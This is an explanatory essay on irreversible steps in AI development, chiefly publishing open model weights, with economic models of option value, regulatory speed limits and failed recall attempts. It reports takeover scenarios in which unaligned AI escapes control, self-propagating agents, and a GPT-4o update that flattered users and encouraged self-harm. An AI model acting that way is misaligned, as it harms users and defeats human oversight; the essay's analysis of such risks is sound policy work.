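# Irreversible steps toward AI catastrophe: releases, publications, self-propagating agents and race commitments

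## What is an irreversible step short of catastrophe?

Some actions in the development of artificial intelligence (AI) fall well short of catastrophe but cannot be undone. The clearest example is publishing a model for anyone to download. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released two language models called gpt-oss in this way, its first such release since GPT-2, as Goldman (2025) noted in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*. No disaster followed that day, but OpenAI could no longer reverse the release.

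People downloaded what is essentially a very large file of numbers. A language model works by long chains of multiplication and addition, and its *weights* are the billions of numbers in those chains, which training adjusts little by little until the output is good. The rest of the software is short and easy to get, so anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model in private, pass it on, and train it further on examples of their own choosing (*fine-tuning*), including examples that teach it to stop refusing dangerous requests. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download. A company that hosts its model instead keeps the weights on its own machines. Customers send text in and get text back, and the company can watch for misuse, repair the model or cut a customer off.

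OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, published with the models, warns that attackers could retrain them for harm and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access. About a week before the planned launch in July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it for more safety tests because weights, once out, "can't be pulled back", as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer* (2025) reported. His colleague Aidan Clark called the model "phenomenal" but said that the standards for a truly open release were high. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), he wrote that "This one can't be deprecated", meaning retired.

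An *irreversible step* is an action short of catastrophe after which no available actor can restore the earlier set of options without unacceptable sacrifices. The *commitment point* is the last moment when somebody can still decline the step. For gpt-oss, that moment came just before OpenAI uploaded it in August 2025, about three weeks later than it would have without Altman's delay. The *point of no return* is the time after which the people trying to prevent a catastrophe can no longer reduce its probability much. Hardly anyone would say that the gpt-oss release took the world past that point.

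"Available" and "acceptable" are loose words, but the definition needs them. A government able to search every hard drive on Earth could perhaps delete gpt-oss, but no such government exists, and few people would want one for that purpose. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar allowance in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), which counts a loss as irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state, and also when something can but is not enough. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every event is irreversible in a trivial sense, since time runs one way and any loss is therefore permanent. The working definition avoids this problem because it concerns options, not past events. Someone who regains the choices they had before has reversed the step, even though they cannot undo what happened in between.

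Irreversibility is also a separate matter from harm. Before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI researchers tried to build the most dangerous version of the model they could, and described the attempt in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. They fine-tuned it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with a web browser to help, and on hacking contests. The result still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. Against other open-weight models it may have added slightly to what people could do in biology. So the step was irreversible and, as far as these tests could tell, close to harmless. (The tests used the fine-tuning methods of 2025, though, and the copies will still be around for whatever methods people invent later.)

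A step can also be harmful but reversible, which is at least as common as the reverse. Suppose a hosted chatbot gives out dangerous medical advice for a week before its developer notices and restores the previous version. Some people have been harmed, perhaps permanently, but putting the bad version online was still a reversible step because the developer has all the options it had before.

An irreversible step short of catastrophe is something a company or government does before any catastrophe, usually for ordinary reasons, and it may or may not make one more likely. The catastrophe itself is the final outcome. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who warned in September 2026 of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", by which he meant a final outcome in which most people could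 die.

### The day it becomes too late

The idea of a point of no return entered discussions of AI risk partly through career advice. In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo observed that if powerful AI is coming soon, plans that take many years to pay off are bad because the benefits may arrive too late. He argued that people should plan around the day when those working to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, rather than the day AI systems take political control, give humans orders and monopolise violence. The loss of influence could come years before the takeover.

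He gave three examples. In the first, a developer has built a superhuman AI agent and kept it confined, but nobody knows how to align it, or make it pursue what its makers intend. Other developers will soon build and deploy their own, and there is no time left to convince them of the danger. Only another unaligned agent could oppose an unaligned agent. Conquest by unaligned AI might take years, but nobody can now prevent it. In the second, fairly weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy. Their abilities improve much faster than the methods for keeping them safe, and they are so profitable that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the third, AI is good at persuasion and little else, but persuasion tools have made public argument so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously. Alternatively, the people worried about AI have themselves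 become worse at finding the truth.

The argument is strong because no AI has yet seized power in any of the three stories, and only the developer's confined agent is superhuman. Kokotajlo also cited the philosopher Toby Ord, who had made the same point about existential risks in general. The effects of climate change, for example, lag so far behind their causes that the world could pass the point of no return long before the damage arrives. Ord advised focusing on "the time when you can do something about it" rather than the time of the event.

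This is hard to dispute as planning advice, since anyone who wants to prevent something has to act before it happens. But it does not show that any of the three stories is likely, or that anybody would recognise the day when it came. A reader objected on the second point in the comments under the post.

The reader compared the situation to a falling ball. A ball of one kilogram, dropped from rest, gains 9.8 units of momentum every second, and when it becomes impossible to stop depends on the strength of the net. A net that can hold 19.6 units will fail after two seconds, and one that can hold 49 units will fail after five. In the same way, a point of no return depends on which interventions people have available, so nobody can find the date first and then use it to work out how strong an intervention they need. The reader argued that a future historian could date an AI takeover, but not the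 loss of influence that led to it. People lose that influence over decades and through countless causes, and some of it was lost in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not devote himself to alignment. Any single date for the loss is at best an approximation.

Kokotajlo had allowed for a gradual loss of control. He defines the point relative to a "we" with some present influence, and in his closing paragraph he acknowledges that control might slip away over several years, or might already have begun to. The reader complained that he treated the gradual loss as an afterthought when it was the real situation. Another commenter defended the single date as a toy model, comparing it to a film about an asteroid. The last moment to deflect the asteroid and the moment of impact are plainly different, and a viewer who confuses them will make useless plans.

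The objection seems right about dates, but the planning advice still holds. The objection is also a good reason to study irreversible steps, because nobody can say on what day influence over AI risk ran out, or will run out, whereas OpenAI knows when it uploaded gpt-oss. When influence drops suddenly rather than gradually, an irreversible step is often the cause, and somebody could have chosen not to take it.

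### Unable to switch off, or unwilling

In *AI Timelines and Points of No Return*, Gabriel Alfour, who co-founded the AI safety start-up Conjecture, distinguishes a hard point of no return, when AI systems are powerful enough to prevent humanity from turning them off, from a soft one, when humanity could turn them off but will not want to. The systems might by then be too entangled with the economy, the armed forces, relations between states or people's romantic lives. Alfour thinks the soft point is underrated, about as difficult to come back from as the hard one, and likely to arrive first. Kokotajlo's story of profitable AI spreading through the economy fits Alfour's definition of a soft point.

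One reader thought the soft point had clearly passed. Another cited GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew when it launched GPT-5 and then restored for paying customers because the public liked it. The example is weak because a company that gives in to its customers loses revenue and pride but can still switch a model off.

A more serious doubt is whether the soft point is irreversible. Alfour's longer account describes it as a loss of political will, where the machines still have an off switch but governments no longer have the will to use it. A commenter replied that will comes and goes, and asked in what sense there is no return. Alfour answered that he meant something worse than a temporary lack of will, a condition in which so much has become captive to AI that no independent will to govern remains. He could once imagine a single G20 country making a ban on superintelligence its own priority,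 but no longer can. The commenter could still imagine it, for instance if AI ruined the labour market and angry voters brought opponents of AI to power.

Neither of them has much evidence, and the commenter's scenarios show only that people could conceivably recover the will to act. But the exchange does clarify how the soft point differs from the hard point, where no human can act at all. At the soft point somebody still can, but the losses from acting grow as more of the economy comes to depend on the systems, and the question becomes who would accept those losses.

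### Four tests for any step

We can better judge how irreversible a step is by asking whether anyone can take it back, whether anyone can contain its effects, who would have to act, and how soon it would be too late to act.

Published weights are nearly impossible to recall. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, says that developers cannot rescind access, and that if a site such as Hugging Face takes a model down, people who have already downloaded it can keep sharing it. Companies that publish weights agree. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which explains how the company decided to publish its Inkling models in 2026, states that "release is irreversible".

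Containing the harm from a step is different from reversing the step, though people often confuse the two. If a burglar has copied a key, the householder cannot get the copy back but can change the lock. Thinking Machines proposes a similar approach, giving defenders access to a capable model before the public so that they can find and fix software flaws before attackers use the model to exploit them. Some kinds of harm are much harder to contain this way than others.

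An irreversible step often makes a remedy harder to carry out because it changes who has to act. One company can switch off a model it hosts, but it loses that control once the weights are public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that government export controls can still do some good, but only at the right chokepoints. A remedy may still be possible on paper, but it would need several governments to agree rather than one willing firm.

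Speed matters because people need time to notice a problem and respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask which problems humanity could leave for advanced AI to solve later. One reason they give for not waiting is that some opportunities to act close early. In September 2026, more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, argued in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) that if AI systems take over the research that improves AI, years of progress could fit into months or less. They cite figures from the AI company Anthropic. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

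"Once an intelligence explosion begins," they write, "the window for action may close." They say "may" because they think such an explosion is far from certain, since shortages of computing power, diminishing returns or slow training runs could all prevent it (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*). One of their proposals is to build in advance a way to shut down high-stakes research experiments, so that people could act quickly if they needed to.

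Four kinds of step are the main candidates for this treatment:

- Releasing a model's weights gives the finished model to everyone who downloads it.
- Publishing a key method gives away the recipe, which readers can carry in their heads.
- Letting loose a *self-propagating agent*, an AI system that can copy itself to new computers and keep running without its developer's help, puts something into the world that spreads by itself, and researchers have already built a prototype virus of this sort, as Jack Clark reports in *Import AI 467*.
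- Entering a race ties each developer's choices to what its rivals will do, so that Pachocki could write in 2026 that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, in a post quoted by Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), while the race went on.

### Precaution and the worst case

The *precautionary principle* is the traditional answer to what a developer or government should do about a step that scores badly on these tests but hasn't been shown to lead to harm. It is a family of rules that call for protection against serious harm before anyone has proved the harm. Sunstein (2003) argued that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some risk, and the principle therefore forbids them all. For example, publishing a model's weights helps attackers, but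 withholding them keeps a tool from defenders and leaves the technology in the hands of a few companies.

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposed replacing it with two narrower rules. Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should give something up now to keep the ability to prevent it later (economists call the value of that ability option value). Under the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, they should take special care against the worst-case scenario. A regulator could follow either rule without the other, since the irreversibility rule applies to gpt-oss even if no one foresees a catastrophe, and the catastrophe rule applies even to a hosted model that its owner could switch off tomorrow.

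*Maximin*, an extreme form of concern with the worst case, means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. An option's worst possible outcome is its *security level*, so maximin picks the option with the highest security level. Some invented numbers illustrate this for a developer who can publish a model or keep it hosted, and does not know whether anyone will try to abuse it. The middle row is an imaginary option, since no developer can call back a published model at the first sign of trouble.

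| Option | Nobody tries to abuse it | Somebody does | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish, no recall | +10 | −100 | −100 |
| Publish, with recall | +10 | −3 | −3 |
| Keep it hosted | +2 | −5 | −5 |

The real choice is between the top and bottom rows, and a developer following maximin would host even if the chance of abuse were one in a million. A developer who weighed outcomes by their probability would publish whenever that chance was below about 8%. The standard objection to maximin is that it ignores probabilities, and its defenders usually confine the rule to special conditions, such as when nobody can estimate them. But if recall were possible, the worst outcome of publishing would be better than the worst outcome of hosting, and even a developer following maximin would publish.

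## Why give up benefits to avoid a step that cannot be undone?

A developer does not have to be as cautious as maximin requires to hold back a release it cannot recall. One that weighs each outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the best average can also have good reason to wait, as long as it expects to know more later. Economists worked out why in the 1970s while thinking about forests.

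The classic treatment is *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* by Arrow and Fisher (1974). In their example, which Sunstein retells, an authority can keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging, but doesn't know how much people will value the forest in future. If it keeps the trees this year, it can still log them next year, whereas once it has logged them, it can't use anything it later learns about their value. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision "should be adjusted to reflect the ...", and that an efficient policy will generally restrict the activity to some extent. The French economist Claude Henry published much the same result that year and called it the irreversibility effect.

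Economists now call the adjustment *quasi-option value*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only where uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn are all present. The "quasi" separates it from an older idea of option value, which concerned what people who dislike risk would pay to keep a place available in case they ever wanted to visit. Quasi-option value does not depend on disliking risk.

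### A worked example

Suppose a developer can publish a model's weights now, one period later (perhaps a year), or never. The release yields benefits of 10 in each period that the model is available (all numbers here are invented). There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case it does 150 of damage in the second period if people can still get it. Nobody knows yet whether it is dangerous, but this will be clear by the end of the first period.

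Releasing now gives a benefit of 10 twice, for a total of 20, but carries a 10% chance of losing 150, which is an expected loss of 15. The expected net gain is 5, so a developer who asked only whether the benefits exceed the expected harm would release.

If the developer waits, it gives up the first period's 10 but learns whether the model is safe. In the 90% of cases where it is, the developer publishes the weights and collects 10. In the rest, it withholds them and gets nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is 4 more than releasing now.

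The developer would do better still if it could recall the model. It would publish at once and collect 10, then leave the model out if it was safe or pull it back if it was not. That second stage would add 9 on average, for a total of 19. The model is just as likely to be dangerous as before, so the whole difference between 5 and 19 comes from being able to recall it. A hosted model comes close to this case.

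Finally, suppose the developer will learn nothing during the first period. At the start of the second, the chance of danger is still 10%, but only one period of benefits is left, so releasing would be worth 10 − 15 = −5. A developer that waited would therefore never release, so waiting is worth 0 and releasing now is better.

| Situation | Release now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recall, truth known after one period | 5 | 9 | Wait |
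| Recall possible, truth known after one period | 19 | 9 | Release |
| No recall, nothing learned by waiting | 5 | 0 | Release |

The quasi-option value here is 9, the difference between the value of waiting for a developer who will learn something (9) and for one who will not (0). A developer who overlooked learning would compare 5 with 0 and publish, and adding 9 to the value of waiting corrects the mistake. The value of the information to the whole decision is only 4, because the developer could get 5 without it. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that quasi-option value and the value of information are distinct in general, although one sets a bound on the other. He also found that some of the conclusions change when development is a matter of degree rather than all or nothing, which matters for gradual releases.

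If there is nothing to learn by waiting, releasing now is better than never releasing as long as the chance of danger is below about 13%. If waiting will show the developer whether the release is dangerous, releasing now is best only when that chance is below about 7%. Anywhere between those figures, not just at 10%, two developers who agree about the benefits and the danger could reasonably make opposite choices because only one expects to learn by waiting.

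Real tests are also less reliable than this. Suppose testing would expose a dangerous model with probability *q* and would never raise a false alarm, and that the developer publishes if the tests find nothing. Waiting is then worth 14*q* − 5, which is more than the 5 from publishing now only if *q* is above roughly 71%. On these numbers, a developer whose tests would catch half of all dangerous models should publish now. This result depends heavily on the developer being right about the 10%.

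### Precaution as a purchase

Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle applies this reasoning to regulation. He advises regulators to treat precaution as buying an option, and compares them to an investor who buys land known to contain gold that is currently too expensive to mine. The owner can mine if the cost falls, and otherwise loses no more than the price of the land. The developer in the example gives up a period of benefits, rather than money, in exchange for the option.

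Sunstein calls the extra amount worth spending an "irreversibility premium", and says that its size depends on the details. In his main case, climate change, greenhouse gases build up irreversibly whether or not anybody decides anything. Precaution there means cutting emissions before all the evidence is in, and opponents of early cuts recommend "wait and learn". With model weights, nothing irreversible happens until somebody uploads the file, so the cautious course is to wait. The economics is the same in both cases, but "waiting" can mean caution in one field and the opposite in the other.

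Sunstein also limits the principle to changes that are for the worse and reasonably large. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, for example, but doesn't call for special precautions. The principle adds something to an ordinary rule about serious harms only because flexibility is useful to people who are going to learn. Otherwise, irreversibility would just be one of the things that make a harm serious, and the ordinary rule would be enough. Regulators who give up benefits to stay flexible have therefore wasted them if they then learn nothing.

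### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

So it matters a great deal how people find out whether a technology is dangerous. They may learn *by waiting*, as researchers run tests over time, whether or not the public is using the technology. Or they may learn *by doing*, where the information comes only from some use of the technology. Two economic models of AI adoption lead to nearly opposite recommendations, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

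Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back and keep suffering damage, which is greater the more capable the technology has become. Their example is secondary schools, which may be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it becomes clear that pupils are learning less. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

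A planner in this economy should switch a sector once the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. That loss is the chance that the disaster strikes that year, times the chance that the sector cannot switch back, times the discounted value of what the sector would then lose. The planner is risk-neutral, so all of the caution comes from irreversibility.

Adoption under this rule is very slow. In the paper's numerical illustration, the planner initially puts the chance that a disaster is coming at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology cannot go back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the planner's estimate falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves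 by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

In the model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because it also does more damage when things go wrong. And if most of its benefits lie in a much richer future, a few years' delay at the start sacrifices relatively little. This result holds only when the damage is large. Where the damage is smaller than what the sector produces, faster improvement speeds up adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions, and the 20% is a rough choice, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts.

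Their planner learns at the same rate whether every sector has adopted the technology or none has. They defend this simplification as not unreasonable, because people can recognise many kinds of misuse without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, drops the assumption. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a real harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so nobody discovers a harm if nobody has adopted AI.

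If adoption is reversible, Gans's planner should often adopt fully and at once, sometimes even when the expected harm in the first period is greater than the benefit. Suppose the damage would be four times the benefit, and the future counts for almost as much as the present. A planner with nothing to learn would adopt only if the chance of damage were below 25%. A planner who learns from adoption and can undo it should accept a chance of almost 40%, because the information is worth the expected early loss.

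Irreversible adoption complicates this because a planner who discovers the harm cannot undo the adoption that has already happened. Gans compares the planner's first move in each case with the move the planner would make if there were nothing to learn. The optimist in the table would adopt AI on current beliefs, and the pessimist would not.

| How the planner learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
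|---|---|---|
| By doing | Adopt faster | Optimist slows down, pessimist may speed up |
| By waiting | No change | Optimist slows down, pessimist does not change |

Surprisingly, someone who thinks a technology probably does more harm than good may still want to release a little of it, even though the release can't be undone, because otherwise they would never find out if they were wrong.

In the worked example, releasing the model to only some users hardly helps. Suppose the developer could do this irrevocably and, as Gans assumes, the chance of discovering the danger equals the share of users who get the model. The best share is about 86%, which is worth 5.3, compared with 5 for releasing to everyone. A release wide enough to reveal a danger reaches too many people for the discovery to do much good.

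Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory testing works when a product behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as medicines and building materials do, and works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in the short term but change people's behaviour more broadly once it is in use. OpenAI used laboratory testing when it tried to build the most dangerous possible version of gpt-oss. Its researchers learned something about the model's dangers in biology and hacking without releasing the weights, but this could not have shown them how the model would affect homework.

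For the harms that worry people most about published weights, then, learning by waiting seems the better description, or at least the better plan, since learning by doing would mean publishing the weights and learning from an attack. A hosted launch is a compromise that lets the developer learn from real use and still switch the model off. But it doesn't fully show what would happen after publication, because customers without the weights cannot alter the model as freely as people who have them.

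### Speed limits

In practice people learn about a technology both by taking it further and by letting time pass. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) put both kinds of learning into one model in *Technology Speed Limits* and ask what a regulator should do about a firm that is keener on the technology than society is. In each period the firm chooses how far to develop or deploy the technology. It can raise that level or keep it the same, but can never lower it. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) gives the reason: "once we have learnt to build bombs, we will always know how to."

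The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It also likes risk more than society does, either because it gets an outsized share of the gains if the technology turns out well or because it escapes some of the harm if it turns out badly. The regulator does not know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants, and uses maximin to choose a rule, picking the one whose worst result across all the possibilities is best.

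The answer is an *adaptive speed limit*. The regulator works out what it would do if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information, and makes that path the ceiling for the firm. The firm may not exceed the ceiling, but below it the firm can do as it likes and pays no tax. The regulator revises the ceiling as news comes in, so it may let the level rise a lot in the next period if the news is good, or not at all if the news is bad.

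The proof is long, but its idea is fairly simple. The regulator has to consider the possibility that the firm knows nothing extra. In that case no rule can do better for society than the regulator's own best path, so no rule can guarantee more than that path delivers. The speed limit never delivers less. A firm under the limit can depart from the regulator's path only by going slower, and because it is biased towards going fast, it does so only if it has seen bad news or wants to keep the level low in case bad news arrives. Society gains from that restraint too.

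A tax on development gives no such protection. Koh and Sanguanmoo showed in the earlier work that a firm paying a steady tax may keep developing as long as nothing goes wrong, becoming just confident enough at each stage to continue, when a regulator with the same beliefs would have stopped. They call this "weak optimism". In the worst case, there is no limit to how bad the outcome can be for society, and only a hard cap rules this out. Rare, extreme harms naturally produce this pattern because no harm is visible before the disaster.

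The regulator must also have reason to keep a rule once it is in place. The firm might speed up or stall to influence the next version of the rule. The regulator might learn enough to dismiss the possibilities the rule was meant to guard against, or lose its reasons to enforce the rule once the technology has advanced. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that both gives the best guarantee and leaves the regulator no reason to replace it later, whatever happens in between.

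These strong results depend on strong assumptions: the technology is either good, so that more of it is always better, or bad, so that more is always worse. There is one firm with no rivals, and the regulator can observe the level and enforce the cap. Most importantly for AI, the firm and the regulator start with the same estimate of how likely the technology is to be good. The guarantee protects society against the firm's secrets and motives, but not against a regulator whose starting estimate is badly wrong, and people mostly argue about that estimate.

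A speed limit need not be slow. Applied loosely to the worked example, the limit would be zero in the first period if the regulator will learn the truth by waiting, and there would be no limit if it will learn nothing. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems did no significant harm and people learned a lot from building them. They leave open where the limits should be and who should set them. The idea fits training runs and customer numbers better than the publication of weights, which goes from no release to full release at once. A regulator could still cap how much more capable each published model may be than the last.

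### What delay loses for good

Waiting is irreversible too, because the developer in the worked example who waits never recovers the first period's benefit of 10. If that period were worth more than 14, say because the model would help doctors during an epidemic, releasing now would be better. Waiting can also require unrecoverable spending, such as wages for a testing team or rent on idle computers. If that spending came to more than 4, releasing now would also be better.

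Sunstein says that regulators are often dealing with "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Cutting the use of fossil fuels may lead a country to rely more on nuclear power, which could do lasting harm, and the country cannot recover the money it spends on new equipment, whatever scientists later discover about the climate. Investment economists reason the same way about a factory, because a firm that builds now gives up the chance to see what happens to the market first. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how their option value relates to the one he and Arrow had found in preserving a forest. Sunk costs make the argument for waiting count against precaution too, because a regulator who may learn that a danger is imaginary has some reason not to spend heavily on preventing it yet.

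Climate economists have tried to find out which effect is stronger. Charles Kolstad in 1996, and Alistair and David Ulph in 1997, showed that the prospect of learning more does not automatically justify deeper emission cuts now. Roughly, today's emissions constrain a later government only if it would want to take more gas out of the air than it emits. If it would be content to emit less from then on, it has lost little flexibility. But money already spent on pollution control is wasted if climate change turns out to be less harmful than feared.

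Their condition applies quite well to AI. If a published model proves dangerous, its developer will want to take back the copies already released, and publishing less in future won't do that. So the option to wait is worth a lot when there is a real chance of serious danger. It was probably worth much less for gpt-oss, because OpenAI's own tests suggested that the model could add little harm.

The case for waiting is therefore stronger when somebody will soon learn something decisive without a release, when a bad result would make people want to recall something they cannot recall, and when the benefits will still be available later. The case for releasing is usually stronger if the only way to learn is through use, if the harm is modest and repairable, or if the benefits go to people who cannot wait. A rival about to release something similar also weakens the case for waiting, because the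 developer who waits may lose the benefits and face the danger anyway.

Some of these losses are hard to compare on one scale. Sunstein describes a second way to understand irreversible harm, in which the loss of a species matters because it was unique and has no substitute, however much people would have paid to keep it. He does not conclude that such things are infinitely valuable, since people trade them against other goods all the time. A patient who dies because a useful tool came a year late is also irreplaceable, so it would be unfair to count only the victims of a release as irreversible losses.

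A developer might also wait to reduce the danger, not just to learn how large it is. This is the case for *pacing*, deliberately developing AI more slowly than possible so that safety work can catch up. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates when pacing would succeed for a lab that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable models and safety research. In this scenario, a regulator caps the monthly risk of catastrophe, here an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and also promises that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot take the lead.

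Gan takes his numbers from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one worked example, the estimated chance of catastrophe is 75% if development runs at full speed. To stay under the cap, safety research has to make the final model 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger almost six times. If the lab spends all its computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research takes about 17 months in total. Development may last no more than 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the cap and the 30-month limit.

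Under one policy that does keep them, the lab first works only on safety, then follows the same full-speed development path with the larger supply of computing power it has by then. If safety research is just productive enough for this policy to work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two years. For anyone who believes the 75% figure, that is an excellent trade. But nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. If it provides very little, the lab gives up those two years of services for almost no benefit, while the models already in use keep adding to the risk.

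## Can released model weights be called back?

In the worked example, the ability to recall a model raised the value of immediate release from 5 to 19. Several companies have tried to recall real models. They could delete their own copies and some held by other people, but none of the recalls described below succeeded.

The best-known attempt to call back model weights followed a leak. On 24 February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use them commercially. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, somebody posted a link to the whole set on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, which lets people downloading a file pass pieces of it to each other, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, sites for sharing code and models, and Meta began sending takedown requests.

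On 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a project that helped people download the weights. GitHub applied the request to 403 repositories (project folders), comprising the original and other users' copies of it. That is about as much as a single notice can do, but it cleared only one site and relied on a copyright claim that the other side could contest. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the site restores contested material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner takes legal action. That June, two US senators complained in a letter to Meta that the full model had appeared online within days and that anyone in the world could now get it (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

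Meta sent its notice about two and a half weeks after the leak, but even a few hours can be too long. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. The developers said they had not released a model for months and did not know the new procedure, Android Authority reported. Several people had already downloaded the model and posted it again, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. WizardLM 2 was probably not very dangerous.

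Microsoft tried again with VibeVoice, a speech model that can generate 90 minutes of conversation between four realistic voices. It published the model on 25 August 2025 and removed the code on 5 September, after finding people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent", according to the notice on its *VibeVoice* (2025) page. By then at least one user had published backups of both the code and the models.

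### What anyone can still do

These withdrawals still had some value. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that a developer can still slow a model's spread by halting downloads, and can make the model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. How much anyone can do depends mostly on how widely the model has already spread.

| Stage | The developer can | A hosting site can | A government can |
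|---|---|---|---|
| Before upload | Decline, or keep the model hosted | Refuse the file | Require tests or a licence |
| First downloads | Delete the official copy | Remove the page | Order the removal |
| Copies on other sites | Send takedown notices | Delete copies and block identical files | Make sites liable for hosting them |
| Altered versions | Offer a better and safer model | Delete versions built for abuse | Outlaw particular uses |
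| Products built on the model | Persuade customers to switch | Do very little | Bar the products from public contracts |

Only the first row lists a way to prevent the irreversible step. The rows below it list ways to make the model harder to find or less attractive to use, and each row involves more people than the one above.

Developers can also attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but a licence works only on people who respect it or whom the developer can sue. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) illustrates how weak such terms are with Meta's licence for its later models, which prohibited military use. Chinese military researchers allegedly used the models anyway.

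A company has much more control over a model it hosts than over one whose weights it has released. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open-weight models that OpenAI released that August. People were downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could not have reversed the release, whatever problems testers found.

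Governments can also use a host's control over a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable hosted models. Officials worried that there might be a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, as Khawam describes. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the government had in effect withdrawn a technology globally with a secret letter.

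The next day, according to Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of a model called GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets any business download the model and run it on its own machines. The Commerce Department could not have withdrawn GLM-5.2 by sending anyone a letter.

The Anthropic case also shows that easy recall has drawbacks. Customers who had done nothing wrong lost a tool overnight, and lawyers still disagree about whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. Even a hosted model can't be fully recalled, because a rival can collect its answers and train an imitation on them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in October 2026 that others had tried this on an industrial scale. Such an imitation is still generally worse than an exact copy of the weights.

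### Counting the copies

Nobody knows how many copies of a popular model exist. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open language models, points out that a company can download a model once and run it from its own servers for years. Cloud services keep copies in the same way. Download counts show roughly which models are popular, but they are a poor estimate of how many copies a recall would have to reach.

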